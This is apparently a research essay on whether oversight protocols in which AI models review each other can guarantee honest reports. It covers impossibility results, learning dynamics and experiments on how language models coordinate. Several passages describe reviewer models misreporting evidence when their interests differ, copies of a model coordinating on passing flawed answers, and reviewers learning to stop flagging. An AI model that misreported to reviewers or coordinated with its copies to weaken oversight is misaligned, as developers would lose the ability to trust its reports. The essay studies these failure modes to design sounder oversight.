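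Ex post guarantees can fail when players' interests overlap but don't coincide. In the software example, suppose each model now gives the other's evidence half the weight of its own, and A's evidence is −0.3. If B's evidence is 0.8, a release is worth −0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1 to A and 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65 to B. If B's evidence is 0.4, a release is worth −0.1 to A and 0.25 to B. A developer might want to release the software only when both models would gain, as they would in the first case but not the second. But B gains from a release in both cases, so with evidence of 0.4 it would report 0.8.

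The rule must therefore make the same decision in both cases. Feng and colleagues link cases like these until they cover every combination of evidence. The only deterministic rules left are "always release" and "never release". This holds for any weight strictly between 0 and 1, so the same impossibility applies to two models with almost identical goals.

The impossibility result rules out only *exact* honesty, though. If the weight is 0.99 and the developer releases the software when the reports add up to more than 0, a model whose partner is honest can gain at most 0.01 by misreporting. A slight preference for honesty would outweigh that gain.

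With payments, even efficient rules can have ex post guarantees when each player's information is a single number. Payments generally don't help when the information has several dimensions, such as how likely a bug is and how much harm it would do. In *The Limits of Ex-Post Implementation*, Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) prove that for typical preferences in this case, the only deterministic rules with an ex post guarantee make the same decision whatever the players know. Any other deterministic rule could have this guarantee only if all players traded off one piece of information against another at the same rate, and typical preferences don't meet that condition.

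Debate avoids these results because its rewards depend on both the models' reports and the judge's check of a final claim, and because its theorems assume the models care only about winning. Kong's multi-task scoring makes honesty dominant without any check, but it also assumes the models care only about their scores and treat each task separately. Neither approach applies if two models care which answer the developer accepts and nobody can check any part of that answer.

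## Do language models act on beliefs about each other?

When honesty isn't a dominant strategy, a protocol's guarantee depends on what the models expect of each other. One objection is that training can bring two models to an equilibrium without either reasoning about the other. If so, the email game and similar games don't describe the models people are building.

### Learning without beliefs

Learning processes can favour one equilibrium over another even when agents have no beliefs about each other's beliefs. *Be Careful Who You Trust* cites a result by Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) that persistent small shocks can select the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run.

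The two-reviewer game shows how this can happen. Suppose ten reviewers play it repeatedly with M = 1 and L = 2. In each round, a reviewer does whatever would have been best against the group's choices in the previous round, except that 10% of the time it does the opposite by accident. Flagging is best if at least two-thirds of the group flagged last time. When everyone has been flagging, four accidental passes in one round are enough to turn the whole group to passing, which happens about once in 80 rounds. Turning the group back to flagging takes seven accidental flags in one round, which happens about once in 110,000 rounds. The group therefore spends nearly all its time passing flawed answers. With L = 0.5, it takes seven accidental passes to turn the group to passing and only four accidental flags to turn it back, so the group spends nearly all its time flagging flawed answers.

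This selection can be very slow. If accidents happen 1% of the time, a group that starts out flagging continues to flag for about 500,000 rounds on average. A training run might end long before that, so its starting point could matter more than the equilibrium it would eventually reach.

In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues found similar selection in simple learning algorithms. In their simulated fund, 30 of 50 investors choose whether to withdraw early. Withdrawing pays 1. Staying pays more when the fund's investments are strong, and less when many others withdraw, because the fund then has to sell assets at a loss. Withdrawing is therefore the cautious choice, like passing, and staying is the risky one, like flagging. Investment strength, θ, ranges from 0 to 1. Withdrawing is dominant when θ is below 0.5, and staying is dominant when θ is above about 0.77. Between those values,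 "all withdraw" and "all stay" are both equilibria.

The algorithms used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action in each situation and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. They had no model of the other investors. After 500,000 rounds, all 30 withdrew when θ was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was above. That value is the risk-dominant cutoff, which a player would also choose if it expected each of the others to decide by tossing a coin.

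Anand and colleagues then replaced the payoff from staying with a lottery that had the same average. A player that cares only about average payoffs should ignore the change, but the algorithms gradually came to withdraw more often, even where staying was dominant. After a few payoffs of zero, an algorithm no longer chose to stay, so it never learned that its estimate of the payoff from staying was too low. Noisy private signals of θ also made the algorithms withdraw more often than theory predicts. Language models learn by different methods, but a reviewer model could similarly learn to stop flagging if its judge sometimes rejected correct flags.

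Training therefore doesn't need higher-order beliefs, as the objection says, but this is not a reason for confidence, because learning can also end in "both pass". Keeping L below M helps with or without such beliefs. Training also doesn't always converge, as Guan and Hou's attempt at prover-estimator debate showed.

### What would count as evidence

Beliefs matter more when a deployed model meets an unfamiliar partner, and many models write out their reasoning before they act. A model's choice may then depend on its partner because the model reacts to the wording of the prompt, or because it expects the partner to act in a certain way. Neither is enough for the email game, which requires beliefs about the partner's beliefs.

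To test cleanly for higher-order beliefs, an experimenter could tell reviewer A that both reviewers have found the flaw, and vary only what B has heard about A. As in the first example of higher-order doubt, A should pass if B thinks there is a 40% chance that A missed the flaw, but can flag if B knows that A found it. A model that switched between flagging and passing in response would be acting on a belief about its partner's beliefs.

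The peer prediction experiments don't help answer this question, because the participants were following prompts to be honest or deceptive. Other experiments are more relevant, but none of those described below varies only what the partner believes.

### How people play these games

People are a useful benchmark because they also depart from the theory. In *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2002) tested a global game on 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, who played in groups of 15. Each student chose between a safe payoff, which was either 20 or 50, and a risky option. The risky option paid Y, a number drawn between 10 and 90, if enough of the group chose it, and nothing otherwise. The higher Y was, the fewer students had to choose the risky option for it to pay.

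In 13 sessions, everyone saw Y. In the other 12, each student saw only a private signal that could be up to 10 points too high or too low. Theory predicts a single cutoff with private signals, but allows many equilibria when everyone sees Y. In the most common version of the game, the average cutoffs above which the risky option succeeded were as follows:

| | Safe payoff 20 | Safe payoff 50 |
|---|---|---|
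| Best cutoff for the group | 20 | 50 |
| Predicted with private signals | 41.8 | 66.0 |
| Observed with private signals | 44.2 | 54.7 |
| Observed when everyone saw Y | 40.5 | 52.8 |

About 92% of the students' strategies fitted a cutoff, as the theory predicts, and avoided dominated choices. But private signals raised the cutoff by only about 2.5 points across all versions of the game, and the cutoffs were about as predictable when everyone saw Y as when signals were private. With a safe payoff of 50, students took the risk far more readily than the theory predicts.

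Heinemann and colleagues could explain most of the results from sessions with public information by assuming that each student expected each of the others to take the risk with probability 2/3. They chose that figure after seeing the data, but the explanation requires no beliefs about beliefs. They also point to earlier experiments in which people did not reason beyond about three levels. This fits Lederman's observation that people in laboratory email games often coordinate after a few messages.

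People respond to who their opponents are. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a *beauty contest*, in which three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to average 50 might choose about 33, one who expects 33 might choose about 22, and so on down to the equilibrium of 0.

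The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against two language models. Since the same people played both versions, the difference reflects their beliefs about the opponents. Students who chose 0 against the models often cited the models' reasoning ability or, more surprisingly, their willingness to cooperate. But the models, early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, had both chosen 50. The students' mistake didn't hurt them, because 0 beats two guesses of 50, but a similar mistake could hurt them in a coordination game.

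### A global game with a language model

Anand and colleagues also ran their fund experiment with a language model, DeepSeek R1-0528, in place of the learning algorithms. Each of the 30 investors was a separate call to the model, with the same prompt and minimal randomness. All of them withdrew when θ was low enough for withdrawing to be dominant, and all stayed when it was high enough for staying to be dominant.

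In the middle range, the calls disagreed. At θ = 0.55, some expected the other investors to stay, and stayed too. Others expected a general withdrawal, gave each action equal odds, or planned for the worst case, and all of these withdrew. The calls generally calculated correctly how many withdrawals would make staying a mistake, but they differed in what they expected the other investors to do, or in whether they formed an expectation at all. Two copies of a reviewer could likewise fail to coordinate even with the same weights, instructions and facts.

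The calls were more consistent when each investor saw only its own private estimate of θ. In every call examined at θ = 0.55, the model reasoned that the other investors would follow a cutoff. Across the range of θ, its choices switched near the cutoff of about 0.57 that the theory of global games predicts. Its switching point was closer to the predicted cutoff than those of Heinemann and colleagues' students, particularly the students with the higher safe payoff.

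This is the best evidence here that a language model can reason about other players' reasoning. To find the cutoff, a player has to work out what an investor exactly at the cutoff would expect the others, each with a private signal, to do. However, the model named global games in some of its reasoning texts, so it may have recognised a textbook problem and applied the known solution. Anand and colleagues argue that the disagreement between calls in the version without private signals is inconsistent with mere recall, but this argument is weaker for the version with private signals, where the approach was the same across calls.

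The fit was also looser in the one run whose reasoning they mapped. At θ = 0.55, with signals up to 0.05 too high or too low, 16 of the 30 investors withdrew. The formula gives an average of about 22.

There seems to be no published test of the email game on language models. A model that recognises the game might pass merely because it knows Rubinstein's result. To control for this, an experimenter could disguise the story and compare L = 2 with L = 0.5. Contagion never starts when L = 0.5, so a model that still passes after many confirmations is either repeating the famous answer or expecting its partner to pass for some other reason.

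### Copies that think alike

A model's partner in oversight is often another copy of itself. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave 16 models and 301 people open-ended tasks such as naming a city or a colour. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, some earned a reward for matching another participant, and some earned one for differing. The participants could not communicate. The table shows how often two of them gave the same answer:

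| | People | Copies of one model | All pairs of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Copies of a model often agree without trying to, which requires no beliefs about each other. But they also adjust their answers to the reward, and some of the changes suggest an expectation about the partner. Models answered "1" 5.8% of the time when asked for any positive number, and 78.8% of the time when they had to match another model. They seem to have looked for an answer that would stand out to both sides, and they often gave this as their aim in their written reasoning. Two reviewers rewarded for agreeing could settle on an uninformative answer in the same way.

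When models were rewarded for differing, they often reasoned that they should pick something obscure. A copy following the same reasoning may pick the same obscure answer. Ballestero and colleagues showed that the models could have done better. When they told models to list up to 100 valid answers and choose one at random, copies agreed 12% of the time, compared with 26% for the same models in the original task.

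In the main experiment, models were told that their partner was another language model. In variations, they were told that it was an exact copy or "another person". This changed what they wrote about the partner, but had little effect on how often copies agreed. Telling models that the partner was a copy raised agreement by 1.7 percentage points when they were rewarded for matching, and lowered it by 2 points when they were rewarded for differing.

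The models' stated beliefs about their partners may have affected their choices in the matching task without changing how often they agreed, because the experiment compared copies with each other. If every copy switched to an answer that a person would be likely to give, the copies would still agree. The differing task gives stronger evidence that these beliefs hardly affect choices. A model that acted on the belief that its partner reasons exactly as it does would have randomized far more, and the models were capable of doing so. Overall, the experiment suggests that models act on expectations about what a partner will do, but gives little sign that they act on more detailed beliefs about how the partner thinks.

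### Reports that may be false

*Be Careful Who You Trust* tested seven models by having groups of copies of the same model play a *stag hunt*. Hunting a stag yields 4 if enough players join in and nothing otherwise, while hunting a hare always yields 2. The players chose in turn on a shared transcript. The experimenters secretly reversed some players' choices, in both the transcript and the payoff calculation, and had the model write a new justification for each reversed choice.

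In the main setting, with five players and at least three needed for a stag, the results were:

| Players whose choices were reversed | Enough originally chose the stag | Hunt succeeded after the reversals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 78% | 12% |

Most of the collapse in the last column comes directly from the program's reversals. If all five players choose the stag and the program reverses four of those choices, only one player is left hunting it. The models' own willingness to take the risk fell much less, from 97% to 78% by this measure.

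The models' choices varied with the transcript. Changing the transcript from no reported stag choices to all stag choices raised the estimated probability of choosing the stag by about 50 percentage points. The visible reports predicted the next player's choice better than the hidden original choices did when the program reversed most choices, but worse when it reversed fewer.

This pattern fits a player that estimates what the others will do and responds sensibly, but it also fits one that copies the majority. With five players and three needed, choosing the stag is worth the risk if each of the other four has at least a 39% chance of choosing it. If players base their estimates on the visible reports, the two approaches therefore lead to different choices only when between 39% and 50% of those reports are for the stag. A rule based on such estimates matched 83% to 85% of choices, depending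 on how it weighted past reports, but many of those matches would also fit imitation.

The prompt also told each player to help the group reach the best equilibrium and to consider whether it trusted the others. This instruction may partly explain why the models kept choosing the stag. A reviewer that maximises its own reward might stop choosing it sooner. The study shows that the models respond to what others appear to have done, and perhaps to expectations about what they will do next, but it doesn't test beliefs about what others believe.

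### How many steps ahead

Another way to look for higher-order beliefs is to measure how many steps of strategic reasoning a model's choices reflect. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, and so on. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025) tested models in beauty contests and placed them between levels 0 and 1, lower than people usually score, though the models' choices moved towards the equilibrium over repeated rounds.

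In *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish shallow reasoning from the effects of noisy choices and difficult games. They fitted a statistical model with a mixture of reasoning levels to the choices of 22 language models in 13 games. Three models trained to reason at length (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) led in most games. Prompting a model to reason step by step raised the estimated depth of reasoning for some models but not for others.

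*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) covers more recent models. Across 25 models and 38 games, strategic depth scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.90 and coordination scores from 0.62 to 0.85, with no consistent differences between developers.

A model can score high for depth without working through the steps, since a model trained on text about beauty contests can choose 0 without any beliefs about its opponents. A low score is little reassurance either, because in theory limited depth can protect "both pass" as well as "both flag", and a model that recognises a familiar argument can jump to its conclusion.

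Games with a known last round are more informative. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, each player gains in any single round by defecting, but both do better if they keep cooperating. In the last round, a selfish player should defect whatever it expects its partner to do. To conclude that it should also defect in the ninth, it has to believe that its partner will defect in the tenth no matter what happens. Each earlier round adds another step of reasoning. Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. It seems to have reasoned that it should defect in the last round, which requires no belief about its partner, but often not that it should defect in the ninth, which does. Alternatively, it may have cooperated until the last round to keep its partner cooperating, which would take more foresight.

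Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran 320 games in which models chose in each period whether to attack, and the first attack ended the game:

| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two players, ten periods announced | 100% |
| Two players, unknown length, with public messages | 42.5% |

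In private, the models often justified attacking as a way to strike before the other side did, which suggests they held beliefs about its intentions. Their choices can't confirm that they acted on such beliefs, because attacking is also the better action in any single period against a peaceful partner. When the models knew that there would be ten periods, they wrote out the argument that cooperation unravels from the last period backwards. This argument implies an attack in the first period, but on average 1.7 peaceful periods came before the first attack. Attacks became much less common when the models could send messages, even though the messages were not binding and left the payoffs unchanged. This effect is harder to attribute to greed alone, so the models probably gave some weight to what their partners said.

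Even a model that forms sensible expectations may base them on outdated experience. Affonso found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% with Gemini 3. A reviewer that learned what to expect from one version of its partner could be badly wrong about the next, even with no uncertainty about higher-order beliefs.
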